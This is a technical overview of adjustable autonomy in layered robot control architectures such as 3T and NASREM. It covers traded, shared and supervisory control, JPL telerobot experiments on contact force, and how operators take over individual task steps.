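# Adjustable autonomy and human intervention in layered robot control

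## Robot control layers and the places where a person can step in

Adjustable autonomy is a machine's ability to change, while running, how much it does without a person. Most automated machines lack this ability because their designers either fix the division of labour between person and machine in advance or give the user only a switch between manual and automatic. A robot with adjustable autonomy can work alone for an hour, leave one awkward step to an operator, resume the job, and later accept a correction to its plan. Engineers developed the idea from the late 1980s onward, largely for space robots and life-support machinery, and NASA funded much of the work.

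Adjustable autonomy developed alongside a way of organising robot software in layers. The control layer, at the bottom, runs fast routines that read sensors and drive motors. The sequencing layer, in the middle, breaks a task into steps, starts the right routines for each step and checks the result. The planning layer, at the top, works out which tasks to do, in what order and by when. An operator can intervene differently at each layer, by steering the arm at the bottom, choosing or repeating a step in the middle, or changing the goal at the top.

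### Why designers wanted a way in

In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, described the difficulty of choosing between humans and robots for work in space. Many tasks are unpredictable or occur only once, so building a special machine for each would be too expensive and add too much weight. Sending a person is dangerous and requires expensive life support. Operating a machine remotely gives the operator poor sensory information and limited dexterity. Sheridan thought the choice between humans and robots was a false one and wanted research on how the two could cooperate.

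*Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) makes the case for human intervention at a crewed Mars base. Nobody can predict everything a rover will meet, and a rover built to handle every rare situation alone would need much more development and computing power. It is simpler to build one that can call for help. Some life-support systems also lack built-in sensors that are sensitive and reliable enough, so a crew member has to take samples by hand and adjust the controls. People must also be able to switch off part of a system to calibrate or repair it.

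Limited crew time, however, is a reason to reduce the need for human intervention. Dozens of people monitored a space shuttle mission around the clock, while one timeline for a 600-day stay on Mars gave each crew member an hour a day for all monitoring, calibration, maintenance and repair. During a 90-day test in a closed chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center, four people spent roughly an hour and a half each day on maintenance and repair alone, even though they had engineers outside to help at any hour and only a small subset of the machinery a Mars base would need. Dorais and colleagues therefore wanted adjustable autonomy to "maximize the capability but minimize the necessity of human interaction".

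### One command through three layers

Much of this work is based on 3T, an architecture named for its three tiers. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) explains it using an imaginary repair robot on a space station.

A human supervisor gives the robot a set of sites to inspect and repair. The planner turns these goals into a partially ordered plan, which fixes the order of tasks only where it matters. The sequencing layer orders the rest during execution. For one site, the plan contains four tasks: navigate to the site, attach to it, unload a repaired camera, and detach.

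Each task includes a statement of what should be true afterwards. The planner searches a library of reactive action packages (RAPs), which are stored procedures in the sequencing layer, for one whose success test matches that statement. The first task matches a navigation RAP, which succeeds when the robot is at the camera site. An interpreter breaks the RAP into smaller ones until it reaches instructions for the control layer: turn the thrusters on, go to these coordinates, wait until the docking arm lines up. These instructions switch on skills, the sensor-driven routines that move the robot.

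Event monitors send results back up to the sequencing layer. An event monitor is a special skill that checks for one condition and reports when it holds, without moving anything. Here the condition is that the end of the docking arm has come within a set tolerance of the site. When the monitor reports this, the sequencing layer records in its memory that the robot is at the camera site. The navigation RAP then passes its test and ends, and the planner marks the task complete and starts the next. The sequencing layer also stops or replaces skills when a time limit expires or when the planner sends a changed plan.

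A RAP can hold several methods for the same task. The RAP for docking with a spacecraft has two, and the interpreter chooses between them by checking the robot's memory for whether the hull contains iron. The robot approaches the spacecraft, then attaches with a magnet if the hull contains iron or grips if it doesn't. Both methods then wait for an event monitor to signal that the robot has docked.

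The layers run at the same time but at very different speeds. A skill cycles in milliseconds, the sequencing layer in tenths of a second, and the planner in seconds to tens of seconds. Obstacle avoidance therefore has to be a skill. Route planning is too slow to be one and would delay every skill that depends on it. A person can roughly keep pace with the upper two layers, but at the skill layer can only supply targets for the fast loops to follow.

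Besides speed, the upper layers suit people better because RAPs and planning operators run through interpreters and can be changed while the robot works, whereas programmers have to compile skills in advance. Bonasso and colleagues therefore concluded that a routine an operator may need to modify during a run belongs in the sequencing or planning layer.

They also deliberately caused failures in a simulated three-armed maintenance robot. When an arm failed, the sequencing layer substituted another arm and the planner reassigned later tasks. After more drastic failures, the planner cancelled work at a whole site, and after enough of them it abandoned the plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

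In an earlier paper of the same title (1995), Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues described a two-armed test facility where they transferred control from the planner to a human supervisor, who worked with RAPs directly. Whenever the hardware failed, the supervisor restarted the skill layer and invoked the current RAP again. They judged this critical to completing several missions. They gave no count of failures and ran no comparison, so this is weak evidence, but it shows why the middle layer is a convenient place for a person to step in, because the supervisor could repeat a whole step without steering the arms or rebuilding the plan.

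### Traded, shared and supervisory control

Three terms recur in this field, and a robot arm that unloads a dishwasher can illustrate all of them.

In traded control, the person and the robot take turns. The arm puts away the plates by itself until it reaches a fork wedged in the rack. The person then takes the joystick, works the fork loose and hands control back. In shared control, both act on the same movement at once. The person steers a glass sideways towards the shelf while the robot keeps it upright and at the right height. In supervisory control, the robot closes all the control loops. The person gives an instruction such as "plates first, then glasses", watches, and stops the arm if it heads for the wrong cupboard.

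Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished sharing control, where the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, where they work on it at different times. People often confuse the two. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, complained that even specialists say "shared control" for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human has a vital role. On their stricter definition, the person and the machine must sense and act together on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. A warning light does not qualify, because the person still decides and acts alone.

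One task can also combine shared and traded control. For example, a driver can share control of the steering with a steering wheel that applies guiding forces, while trading control of the speed with a cruise control system that keeps the distance to the car ahead.

### Five grades of control

In *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues (1997) arranged the possibilities on a five-grade scale and linked each to a part of the 3T architecture.

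| Grade | What the person does | What the robot does alone | Where the person's input enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Controls every movement at all times | Nothing | The motor servos, bypassing 3T |
| Guided | Guides the robot throughout the task | Helps with parts such as grasping or avoiding obstacles | Control layer |
| Traded | Takes complete control for a difficult subtask or a rescue, then gives it back | Most tasks | Sequencing and control layers |
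| Supervisory | Watches constantly; can stop the robot or rearrange its tasks | Nearly everything | Sequencing layer |
| Teaming | Works as a fellow team member and communicates about goals | Its own part of the joint task | Planning layer |

Traded control is hard to place in a single grade because it needs access at two layers. Kortenkamp and colleagues called it a mixture of supervisory and guided control. It is attractive because human skill is expensive in space, and trading control reserves that skill for the moments that need it. Shared control has no grade of its own, but guided control comes close, since the person sets a direction and one of the robot's skills adjusts the path around obstacles.

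When they proposed the scale, its inventors had seriously developed only traded control, and even there they had concentrated on the sequencing layer. For the other four grades, the scale shows where a person could connect to the software but gives no evidence of how well people perform at those points.

### What "level of autonomy" can mean

A single scale also suggests that autonomy is one quantity, which a designer can turn up or down. Dorais and colleagues listed four different things that people may mean by a system's level of autonomy, and used a rover to explain them:

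- **Complexity of commands.** "Find evidence of stratification in a rock" demands more than "go straight 10 meters".
- **Number of subsystems.** A rover that controls both its wheels and its science instruments has more autonomy than one that controls only the wheels.
- **Override.** A rover has more autonomy if it can block a command that would harm it, or recover from a mechanical fault by itself.
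- **Duration.** Running alone for a year takes more autonomy than running alone for a day.

A robot can rank high on some measures of autonomy and low on others. For example, one rover might work through a stored list of short, straight drives for a year. It refuses any order that would tip it over, but its instruments stay off unless a scientist operates them. A second rover could search for layered rock using its wheels, camera and drill, but only for an afternoon, and it would obey a command that drains its batteries. The first rover ranks higher on duration and the ability to override commands, while the second ranks higher on task complexity and the number of subsystems it controls, so there is no useful answer to which is "more autonomous" overall.

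The distinction matters when a person steps in. A crew member may want to aim the camera while the rover keeps driving itself, which reduces the number of subsystems under automatic control. Or the crew member may want to drive the rover directly but still have it block any move that would overturn it. Neither is possible if the designer provides only a single autonomy setting for the whole rover.

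### Sheridan's scale and NASREM

Around 1945, Goertz developed mechanical linkages at Argonne National Laboratory that let people handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Computers later made it possible to hand part of the work over to the machine, an arrangement Sheridan compared to a supervisor working with a subordinate. The person gives the machine goals, constraints, suggestions and orders, and the machine reports its progress and difficulties and provides raw sensor data on request.

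Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report also introduced a widely used ten-level scale of automation. At the first level, the person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out. At the fifth, the computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves, and at the sixth, it announces the action in time for the person to stop it. At the tenth, the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone. The scale describes who decides and who is informed, but not where the person fits in a control system. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

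NASREM, a 1980s reference model for robot control software, defined the person's place in the control layers. Albus, McCain and Lumia (1989) revised a 1987 version in *NASA/NBS Standard Reference Model for Telerobot Control System Architecture (NASREM)*. Lumia and Fiala reported in *The Flight Telerobotic Servicer* that NASA had adopted the model for a two-armed robot that was to build and maintain the space station.

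The model has six levels, each roughly ten times slower than the one below, from milliseconds at the motor servos to minutes at mission planning. A person can step in at any level. At the lowest, the operator moves a replica of the arm or commands single joints. One level up, the operator directs the whole arm with a joystick. At successively higher entry points, the operator can mark out safe paths, call for elementary moves such as bringing the gripper to a certain pose, or name a task on an object, such as removing a module. At the top entry points, the operator can reassign robots between service bays and change mission priorities.

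Albus and colleagues described limits on this freedom that later designers also faced. A person could interrupt "at any time" only loosely speaking, because the software would accept an interruption only at certain frequent points, when its clock advanced or a subtask ended. Taking complete control at one level disabled the levels above it, although some higher safety functions should keep running. After the intervention, the automatic system could continue from where the person had left off or restart from the point of interruption.

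NASREM was a specification, and Bonasso and colleagues noted that the systems built from it were mostly for remotely operated robots. They found that, apart from its global model of the world, NASREM had all the data and control paths that 3T later had. It also allowed control to be partly manual and partly automatic. For example, an operator might turn a camera while the robot moved it through space, or the software could add the person's input to its own, each weighted by a set percentage, to control the position, speed and force of the robot's hand.

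## Sharing and trading control of a robot arm's movements

NASREM allowed software to blend an operator's input with its own in fixed percentages. A single blend works poorly for an arm that has to touch things. Mixing two slightly different paths is usually harmless in empty space, but a position error of a couple of millimetres against a metal surface can produce enough force to jam or break a part. The right blend depends on the direction of movement and on whether the tool is touching anything.

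Hayati and Venkataraman (1992), in *Bilevel Shared Control for Teleoperators*, patented a method that sets the mixture of human and automatic control separately for each direction. They developed it at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). They argued that earlier shared systems had made the operator responsible for keeping the arm stable, which they considered acceptable in a nuclear plant but not in space, where signals arrive late.

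### A common frame and a weight for each direction

The design has two levels. The task level works out what motion and force the arm should produce, and the execution level drives the motors to produce them. In the version for space, only the task level combines the operator's commands with the software's. The execution level tracks whatever command it receives, whether it came from the operator, the software or both.

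Both commands must first use the same coordinates. The operator moves a hand controller, a handle that can shift and turn in every direction, while the software plans movements relative to the work. Hayati and Venkataraman therefore convert both into a task frame, a set of axes centred on the tip of the arm or, during contact, on the point of contact. A computer near the operator converts the handle's movements into coordinates fixed to the robot's base. A computer beside the robot then converts these into the task frame, because it has the most recent joint angles.

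The task frame has six directions, three along straight lines and three of rotation. In each direction, the arm can either move freely or press against something. A peg halfway into a hole can slide along the hole, but sideways it can only push on the wall. For motion, the combined command is:

α_S = Ω_A Π α_A + Ω_T Π α_T

- **α_A** and **α_T** are the motions that the autonomous software and the teleoperator command. Each is a list of six numbers, one per direction.
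- **α_S** is the shared command that goes to the execution level.
- **Π** is the selection matrix. It has a 1 on its diagonal for each direction in which the arm can move freely and a 0 everywhere else, so it deletes motion commands that would drive the tool into a surface.
- **Ω_A** and **Ω_T** are the mixing matrices, also diagonal. For each free direction *i*, Ω_A contains a weight W_i between 0 and 1, and Ω_T contains 1 − W_i.

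A second equation of the same form mixes force commands in the remaining directions. Because the matrices are diagonal, the equations mix commands separately in each direction. If W is 0.25 along one axis, and the software commands 4 mm while the operator commands 8 mm, the arm moves 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7 mm. Setting every W to 1 gives pure autonomy, and setting every W to 0 gives pure teleoperation. A designer can also reserve a single direction for the operator or the software.

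When the communication delay is significant, the person may influence only the free directions, and the software controls all forces. This is because a command that arrives late during contact can make the arm unstable, while in open space it only changes the arm's path.

The planner must also receive the shared command. Otherwise it would compare the arm's final position with the path it had planned, which the arm never followed, and assess the task incorrectly.

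The weights can vary. In some later systems, motors in the handle guide the operator's hand, and how tightly the operator grips the handle adjusts the guidance. Operators performed better with this arrangement than with manual control or weak, fixed guidance.

### Inserting a peg both ways

Suppose an arm has to push a round peg into a hole. The z axis runs along the hole, and x and y run across it. While the peg is in the air, all six directions are free and the operator can steer it anywhere. Once the tip is inside, a designer could divide the directions like this:

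| Direction | What the peg can do | Who commands it |
|---|---|---|
| Along z | Slide in or out | Operator (W = 0) |
| Rotation about z | Turn | Software (W = 1), which holds the angle steady |
| Along x and y | Press on the wall | Software, with a target force of zero |
| Rotation about x and y | Lever against the wall | Software, with a target torque of zero |

If the peg goes in slightly crooked, a sensor in the robot's wrist detects a sideways force. The force controller shifts and tilts the hand until that force disappears, while the operator keeps pushing. At the bottom of the hole, the peg can no longer slide inwards, so the software has to control force along the hole's axis (z) too.

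The method assumes that friction is negligible, which is doubtful for a tight peg. If the peg wedges, z still counts as a free direction, and the equation doesn't limit how hard the operator's command drives the peg, so a practical system needs a separate force limit.

Under traded control, the operator steers the peg in all six directions until it is just in front of the hole, stops, and hands over control. The software then aligns the peg, inserts it under force control and releases it, while the operator watches and can interrupt. In the equation, every W jumps from 0 to 1 at the handover and back to 0 at the end.

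Matijevic's *The Telerobot Testbed* describes a division of work at JPL in which the operator made all the large movements and the software took over for the last tens of centimetres. When the operator judged the work complete, the software moved the arm clear and offered control back. Planning a path across a whole worksite requires a model of every obstacle in it, whereas the final approach requires the positions of only a few objects. The operator's camera view is also often worst near the point of contact.

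### Conflicting commands and badly timed switches

Sharing control can fail even when both commands are sensible. Suppose a post is directly ahead of the arm, and the operator steers 20 mm to the left of it while the software steers 20 mm to the right. If each command has a weight of one half, the sideways motions cancel and the arm hits the post. Assigning each direction of motion entirely to either the operator or the software avoids this, and JPL's engineers usually defined shared control that way.

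Motions in separate directions can still interfere with each other if the software adds several corrections together. In *Supervised Autonomous Control, Shared Control, and Teleoperation for Space Servicing*, Backes described this happening as a JPL arm opened a hinged door. One routine commanded a 30-degree turn about the hinge. Another moved the hand to relieve any force on the knob, but opening the door required force on the knob. The door reached only 21.6 degrees, then began to swing shut under its own weight. Backes added virtual springs, a software correction that pulls the hand back towards its planned path, and the door opened the full 30 degrees. No operator was steering during this trial, but an operator's movements would be added to the same sum.

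Trading control avoids conflicts between simultaneous commands, but the arm will lurch at the switch if the software's first target is the arm's position before the operator moved it. JPL's software reduced this risk by treating teleoperation as a program that held the arm at its present position and added the operator's movements, so handing over control only required starting a different routine. Its path generator, which Backes described, also calculated its starting point from the arm's actual position.

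The timing of the handover depends on how accurately the software can locate the work. Matijevic gave figures for the JPL testbed, where some grasps left only 2.5 mm of clearance on either side:

- Machine vision located an object to about 2 mm, but only from within a metre and with a carefully calibrated camera.
- Relying on a camera calibrated in only one position gave errors of 1 to 2 cm.
- An operator who matched a wire-frame model to the object on the video screen could locate it to about 1 cm from 3 or 4 metres away.
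- Measuring the gap between gripper and object within the same picture reduced the error to about 3 mm from a metre away.

If the operator hands over control after only the long-range measurement, the software may therefore have to make a 2.5 mm fit with a 1 cm error. JPL later used objects with at least a centimetre of clearance, for which the 3 mm measurement was accurate enough.

Taking control back at the wrong moment is also risky. An operator who interrupts a half-finished insertion suddenly has to manage all six directions, including the sideways forces the software had been keeping near zero.

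### The JPL telerobot and its modes

JPL's telerobot programme began in 1985. *The JPL Telerobot Manipulator Control and Mechanization Subsystem (MCM)*, by Hayati, Lee and colleagues, describes a system with two industrial arms that did the work and a third that aimed a pair of cameras. The operator held two force-reflecting hand controllers, whose motors pushed against the operator's hands in response to forces at the robot's wrists. JPL kept the operator's station separate from the robots' site so that engineers could add a delay between them.

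The system had three modes. In teleoperation, the arm tracked the operator's hand. In supervised autonomy, the operator prepared commands and could save, simulate or edit them before the robot carried them out. In shared control, the operator typically guided the arm's motion while the software regulated contact forces.

Removing a bolt could combine manual and automatic control. The operator first requests teleoperation through the planning software, which then allows for changes in the arm's position and surroundings. As the operator moves the arm, the software checks that it stays out of forbidden areas. The operator marks the bolt head on the video image, which locates it to within a few millimetres, and the camera arm then views the bolt and the robot's hand together to measure the remaining gap. The operator then gives a single command to remove the bolt. The software checks the joint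 limits, positions the arm, runs the removal routine and reports success or failure.

Backes specified forces for several tasks. To install an electronics card, the operator used the hand controller to start it in its slot while force control relieved any pressure against the sides. The software then slid the card in with a target force of 15 newtons and seated it with 60 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6 kg object. This let the operator find the slot by eye and leave the software to apply a push that is hard to judge on a video screen.

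The operator and the software shared control throughout a dome-cleaning task. The operator could slide a pad in two directions across the surface and turn it about a third axis. The software pressed the pad down with a target force of 20 newtons and tilted it to follow the curve. Backes reported that the operator could polish the dome but could not damage it with the hand controller.

Sharing control also made it easier to use two arms. Matijevic described an operator using one hand controller to move an object that both arms held, while the software adjusted the arms to minimise the net force on it. Without this help, the operator would have to coordinate two hands closely enough to avoid pulling the object apart or crushing it.

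These demonstrations covered realistic work. *Experiences with the JPL telerobot testbed* describes an almost completely automated sequence in which the robot grappled and repaired a satellite, but reports that combining the different control methods was very difficult.

### Effects on contact force and task time

In shared compliance, a form of local force control, the arm follows the operator's hand but yields to contact as if a damped spring connected it to the tool. In experiments at JPL, this reduced contact forces more clearly than it reduced task times.

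In *A New Scheme of Force Reflecting Control*, Kim reported an experiment in which three trained operators used eight control modes to insert a peg about 25 mm across into a hole with 0.25 mm of clearance. Completion times were similar in the seven modes in which the arm copied the position of the hand, but compliance, force reflection or both greatly reduced contact forces. In an earlier experiment with a replaceable spacecraft module, operators could complete the exchange with either aid but not without one. Compliance gave shorter times and lower forces than force reflection.

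Force reflection did worse partly because it was so weak. Operators felt only one pound of force for every ten at the robot's hand, and a stronger setting made the system oscillate. Kim explained this with an approximate limit:

G ≤ 1 / (s × K × C)

G is the fraction of the robot's contact force that the operator feels. The scale factor s is the distance the arm moves for each unit of hand movement. K is the combined stiffness of the arm and whatever it touches, and C is how far the operator's hand gives way under a unit of force. With s = 1, K = 25 pounds per inch and C = 0.4 inches per pound, G can be no more than about a tenth, so an operator with a soft hand controlling a stiff arm feels only a small part of the contact force.

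Kim solved this by making the robot yield and using the resulting position error to drive the handle. Suppose the arm yields a quarter of an inch per pound, and the handle pushes back with four pounds for each inch of difference between the commanded and actual positions. A one-pound contact then produces one pound at the handle, ten times the earlier fraction. The drawback is a slower response, which Kim's operators noticed.

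Das, Zak and colleagues ran a more thorough comparison in *Performance Experiments with Alternative Advanced Teleoperator Control Modes*. Seven people used one arm to remove and replace a screw on a mock-up of the Solar Maximum satellite, which astronauts had repaired in 1984. Each person tried seven control modes three times each, in random order. In position control, the arm copies the position of the operator's hand. In rate control, the distance the operator pushes the handle sets the arm's speed.

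| Control mode | Mean time | Mean contact force | User rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, with compliance and Kim's force reflection | 58 s | 3.0 lb (13 N) | 6.9 |
| Position, with compliance | 67 s | 6.3 lb (28 N) | 6.1 |
| Position, with ordinary force reflection | 71 s | 7.8 lb (35 N) | 6.7 |
| Position alone | 75 s | 10.4 lb (46 N) | 5.0 |
| Rate, with ordinary force reflection | 101 s | 12.9 lb (57 N) | 3.9 |
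| Rate, with compliance | 109 s | 10.4 lb (46 N) | 3.6 |
| Rate alone | 144 s | 15.6 lb (69 N) | 2.3 |

Adding compliance to position control reduced the average force by about 40 per cent and the time by about 11 per cent. The time difference was smaller than the usual variation between trials, and Das and colleagues did not test this comparison statistically. They did find significant advantages for position control over rate control and for Kim's combined method over compliance alone.

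People rated ordinary force reflection slightly higher than shared control with a compliant arm, although they pressed harder when using force reflection. Das and colleagues suggested that operators may feel less in control of a compliant arm because it moves by itself in response to contact.

Manual work can also improve a great deal without sharing control with the robot. Hannaford and Wood (1989), in *Performance Evaluation of a 6 Axis High Fidelity Generalized Force Reflecting Teleoperator*, found that force feedback cut the average time for a set of peg tasks from 105 to 59 seconds. Only the contact phases got faster, with insertion falling from 31 to 11 seconds and extraction from 35 to 10, while free movement stayed at 32. However, the five operators finished all trials in one mode before starting the next, so practice may have affected the result. In a task with Velcro blocks, force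 feedback increased the time from 72 to 83 seconds but still reduced the forces.

None of these experiments compared shared with traded control. Matijevic described a planned experiment that would repeat a module exchange under manual, traded and shared control, with and without a two-second delay, but gave no results. The measurements support leaving contact forces to a local controller, but they don't show whether an operator should share control of an insertion or hand it over completely.

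### Manual set points and safeguards in skills

The 3T architecture offers a simple way for a person to intervene in the control layer. A skill that moves an arm needs a set point, meaning the position or speed it should achieve. Either a RAP or a hand controller can supply the set point. The skill runs the same control loop in either case, so programmers don't need a separate manual version.

This arrangement also preserves the safeguards. If the skill checks joint limits after it receives a set point, the check applies whether the set point came from software or a person. An operator can push the handle as far as it goes, and the elbow will still stop short of its limit. Full teleoperation, which bypasses 3T, loses any protection that exists only in the skills.

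JPL's arm software, which was separate from 3T, shows in detail how such protection can work. Every 10 milliseconds, Backes's routine added together the planned path, the operator's movements, the force corrections and a correction that pushed each joint away from its limit. It also capped the speed of the operator's input. If a joint still came too close to its limit, or the contact force exceeded a threshold, the routine stopped the arm and reported the reason.

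A harder case is a singularity, a posture in which joints line up and the arm loses the ability to move in some direction. In *Implementation and Design of a Teleoperation System*, Lee pointed out that an operator who steers towards one may be making a mistake or may want the arm to change posture. In JPL's system, the operator could press a button near the singularity to let the arm change posture. Otherwise, the arm "bounced off" and kept its existing posture.

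These safeguards cover only what the robot can measure. A force sensor at the wrist registers a jammed peg but not a forearm pressing against a beam, because the beam touches the arm above the sensor. The operator has to prevent that kind of collision, or the robot has to avoid it using a model of its surroundings.

### Remote arms for nuclear work

Operators in the nuclear industry usually worked close to the machinery, behind a shield, so force reflection could work without the long communication delays of space. This made it practical to leave all the movements to a person.

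Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee took this approach with the M-2, a pair of force-reflecting arms that it developed with Central Research Laboratories. The arms copied the operator's movements and returned contact forces to the operator's hands. The US Department of Energy used them in a facility for demonstrating remote maintenance of nuclear fuel reprocessing equipment. The operator did both the planning and the fine manipulation, relying on the machine for reach and a sense of touch.

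Trials of such arms gave results similar to JPL's. Hannaford and Wood described a 1987 study by Draper, Moore and Herndon in which force feedback had no significant effect on completion time but improved other measures, including errors and peak force. In a contaminated cell, a dropped part or damaged connector may require another remote repair, so gentler operation can be worthwhile even if it is no faster.

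NASA also drew on this nuclear experience. Its Langley Research Center commissioned experiments with the M-2 and sponsored a new Oak Ridge design, the Laboratory Telerobotic Manipulator. The engineers expected to rely on teleoperation to build the space station and initially operate it, and to add automatic functions gradually.

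## Giving a person individual steps of a robot's task

When an operator takes over an arm, the software loses track of the task's progress as well as the arm's position. If the operator tightens a bolt by hand, the software needs confirmation that the bolt is tight before it can start the next step. Otherwise it may tighten the bolt again, or wait indefinitely for a routine that never ran.

In 3T, the sequencing layer handles giving individual steps to a person. Kortenkamp and colleagues had extended the RAP system so that one sequencer could command several robots, each with its own set of skills. They then added the person as another agent. The sequencer can assign a step to a robot or to the operator, and in both cases it uses sensors to check whether the step worked.

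### Three settings and a question

The steps that change hands are primitives. A primitive is a RAP that switches on skills directly instead of calling other RAPs, such as "move the arm above the battery" or "close the gripper". Each primitive has a level of autonomy, which determines who carries it out:

| Setting | Who performs the primitive | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The robot | Nothing, except on request |
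| Semi-autonomous | Whoever the operator chooses, one primitive at a time | The sequencer's agenda of steps |
| Teleoperated | The operator | The agenda and every update to the robot's memory |

Under the "teleoperated" setting, the RAPs still determine which step comes next, and the operator supplies only the action. The term is narrower here than in the five-grade scale, where teleoperation bypasses 3T completely.

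Kortenkamp and colleagues thought the semi-autonomous setting was perhaps the most useful. Before each primitive, a window prompts the operator to give that one step to the robot or do it personally. The operator can also end the prompts by choosing "robot takes over", which switches to the autonomous setting, or "human takes over", which switches to the teleoperated one.

They illustrated this with a simulated robot that had to pick up a light on a space station and stow it in a pouch. The robot's left arm is already beside the light, so the first question is about the grasp. The operator chooses to do it but mistakenly closes the right gripper, which grabs a nearby fire extinguisher. The sequencer is waiting for a grasp by the left arm, so it doesn't move on. The operator notices and closes the left gripper, and the sequencer checks off the step. At the next question, the operator selects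 "robot takes over", and the robot stows the light without further questions. The right gripper is still holding the extinguisher, and the sequencer needs extra checks to detect side effects like this.

### One step with two methods

A RAP can already hold several methods for the same task, so giving a step to a person only requires another method. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Whitney (1997), in *Using a Robot Control Architecture to Automate Space Shuttle Operations*, published code for several primitives that they had written for the space shuttle's robot arm. One of them sets a switch on a control panel before a test of the arm's joints. With both methods written out in simplified form, it looks like this:

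```
RAP set-switch (panel, position)
  succeeds if: the switch on panel is at position

  method ROBOT
    use if:    level of autonomy is "autonomous"
    do:        command the switch to position
    wait for:  switch reported at position, or 15 seconds

  method PERSON
    use if:    level of autonomy is "teleoperated"
    do:        ask the operator to set the switch
    wait for:  switch reported at position, or 15 seconds
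```

The interpreter first runs the success test. If the switch is already in the right position, the RAP ends and nobody has to do anything. Otherwise, the interpreter uses the method that matches the current setting and runs the success test again when the wait ends. If the switch still hasn't moved, the interpreter retries the step up to twice. After that, the step fails, and the RAP above it has to respond.

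In the semi-autonomous setting, the interpreter prompts the operator when it checks the level of autonomy. The operator's answer determines which of the two methods the interpreter uses, so this setting doesn't need a third.

Adding the person's methods took little programming. Bonasso and colleagues changed the primitives but wrote no new skills, and the RAPs above the primitives stayed the same apart from messages to the operator. They credited this to having designed the system for full autonomy first. A robot that works alone already needs sensors to check its own work, and it can use them to check a person's work too.

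A person's method can also specify less than the robot's. When the robot does the joint test, the software chooses a joint, drives it in one direction, and repeats this until it has tested every joint both ways. When a person does the test, the software only displays how many joints remain. The operator can test the joints in any order, because astronauts had wanted a monitor that didn't get in the way of experienced people. The event monitor reports which joint moved and in which direction, and the sequencer checks off that combination.

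### Separating action from monitoring

3T separates acting from monitoring, so the sequencer can mark a step complete even if the robot didn't perform it. The skills that act are called "blocks", and the event monitors are called "events". Closing a gripper is a block, while detecting that the gripper has closed on something is an event. If a single routine did both, switching it off to let a person work would also switch off the report of success. In 3T, the person replaces the block while the event keeps running.

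This separation can also protect the operator. *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* (Schreckenghost, 1999) describes life-support software whose monitoring programs ran separately from the control programs and kept issuing warnings while people operated the equipment by hand.

Sometimes a person does a step in a way that the usual sensor can't detect. For example, if a device's electrical switch is disabled, the operator may have to use a manual switch that sends no signal. Kortenkamp and colleagues suggested that the robot could watch the manual switch with a camera. The method for the person's step then needs a different event but the same success test.

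People can also work more slowly or more quickly than robots. In the joint test, an operator who waits more than 15 seconds before moving a joint causes the same timeout as a command that never reached the arm. When Bonasso and colleagues used their software to follow astronauts on a 1996 shuttle flight, the crew tested the arm's hand controllers five to ten times faster than the arm's joints would have moved. The software stopped with an error after three axes, although the crew had finished the test. Bonasso and colleagues considered letting a fast event skill follow the entire test and report to the sequencer only at the end or if something went wrong.

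### The TaskBoard from start to finish

In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues designed a maintenance task that a robot could do mostly, but not entirely, alone. The TaskBoard was an experiment bay under a shielding blanket and a hard cover. Inside were a battery, two maintenance bolts and a set of crystals, which were green if ready for inspection and red if not. The robot was an arm with a two-jaw gripper, and it had cameras on a motorised head.

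The operator chooses the jobs, adjusts the plan if necessary, and presses "Go". The planner then sends the tasks to the sequencer one at a time.

The first task is to remove the blanket. The arm isn't dexterous enough, so a person at the bay has to do it, and the sequencer doesn't prompt for a choice of who performs the step. It switches on an event that uses colour vision to detect whether the blanket is off, then waits. Once the blanket is off, the sequencer reports success to the planner, which sends the next task. The robot twists the cover's two bolts, grasps the handle and lifts the cover away.

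Next, the robot exchanges the battery. It doesn't have the position or angle of the battery's handle in advance, so the sequencer first uses the vision system to confirm that the battery is there and to locate the handle. The arm moves to just above the handle while the vision system keeps updating the handle's location, so the arm can still reach it if the battery shifts. The arm then moves down and closes the gripper until its contact switches touch. An event compares the gap between the jaws with the width of the handle. If they match, the grasp is good. Otherwise, the RAP tries again. The arm lifts the battery out, sets it aside, and installs a new one that was lying ready. The robot then locates the two maintenance bolts by vision and tightens them.

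The robot picks up each green crystal and holds it in front of the cameras. An expert has to decide from the image whether the robot should put the crystal back into the bay or set it aside and insert a new one. The robot then carries out the decision without the expert moving the arm. The planner schedules the expert to watch the whole time the robot is replacing crystals, so the robot shouldn't have to hold up a crystal with nobody watching.

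Once the robot has dealt with every green crystal, it replaces the cover and twists its bolts. A person then puts the blanket back.

The operator can interrupt at any point. Suppose the arm stops beside the battery handle instead of above it, and the software hasn't detected the mistake. The operator selects "manual" in the level-of-autonomy menu. The sequencer safely stops the current action and switches on the teleoperation skills. On the screen, the operator moves a wireframe model of the arm to the right place and sends that position to the robot. The software still prevents the arm from exceeding its joint limits. The operator then selects "autonomous", and the sequencer checks the state of the world and resumes the task.

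Kortenkamp and colleagues gave two other reasons for an operator to take over. If the vision system fails to find an object, the operator can guide the arm to it. The operator may also want practice in order to be competent when the robot needs help later.

The TaskBoard and the simulated space station were demonstrations, not controlled experiments. The developers reported no completion times, error rates or counts of interventions, and they didn't compare the system with an operator who drove the arm throughout. The TaskBoard shows how one program can allow for a step that only a person can do, an expert's decision and an unplanned takeover, but not whether this saves the operator time.

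### Asking fewer questions

Answering questions could easily take up all the time the robot saves. On the TaskBoard, every primitive was semi-autonomous by default. Removing the battery takes at least six primitives: move above the handle, move down, close the gripper, lift, move to the side, and let go. If the operator needs five seconds to read and answer each question, the robot spends half a minute waiting. The operator also has to stay at the screen throughout, which defeats much of the purpose of automating the task. Most answers are also predictable, since someone who lets the robot move above the handle will usually let it move down.

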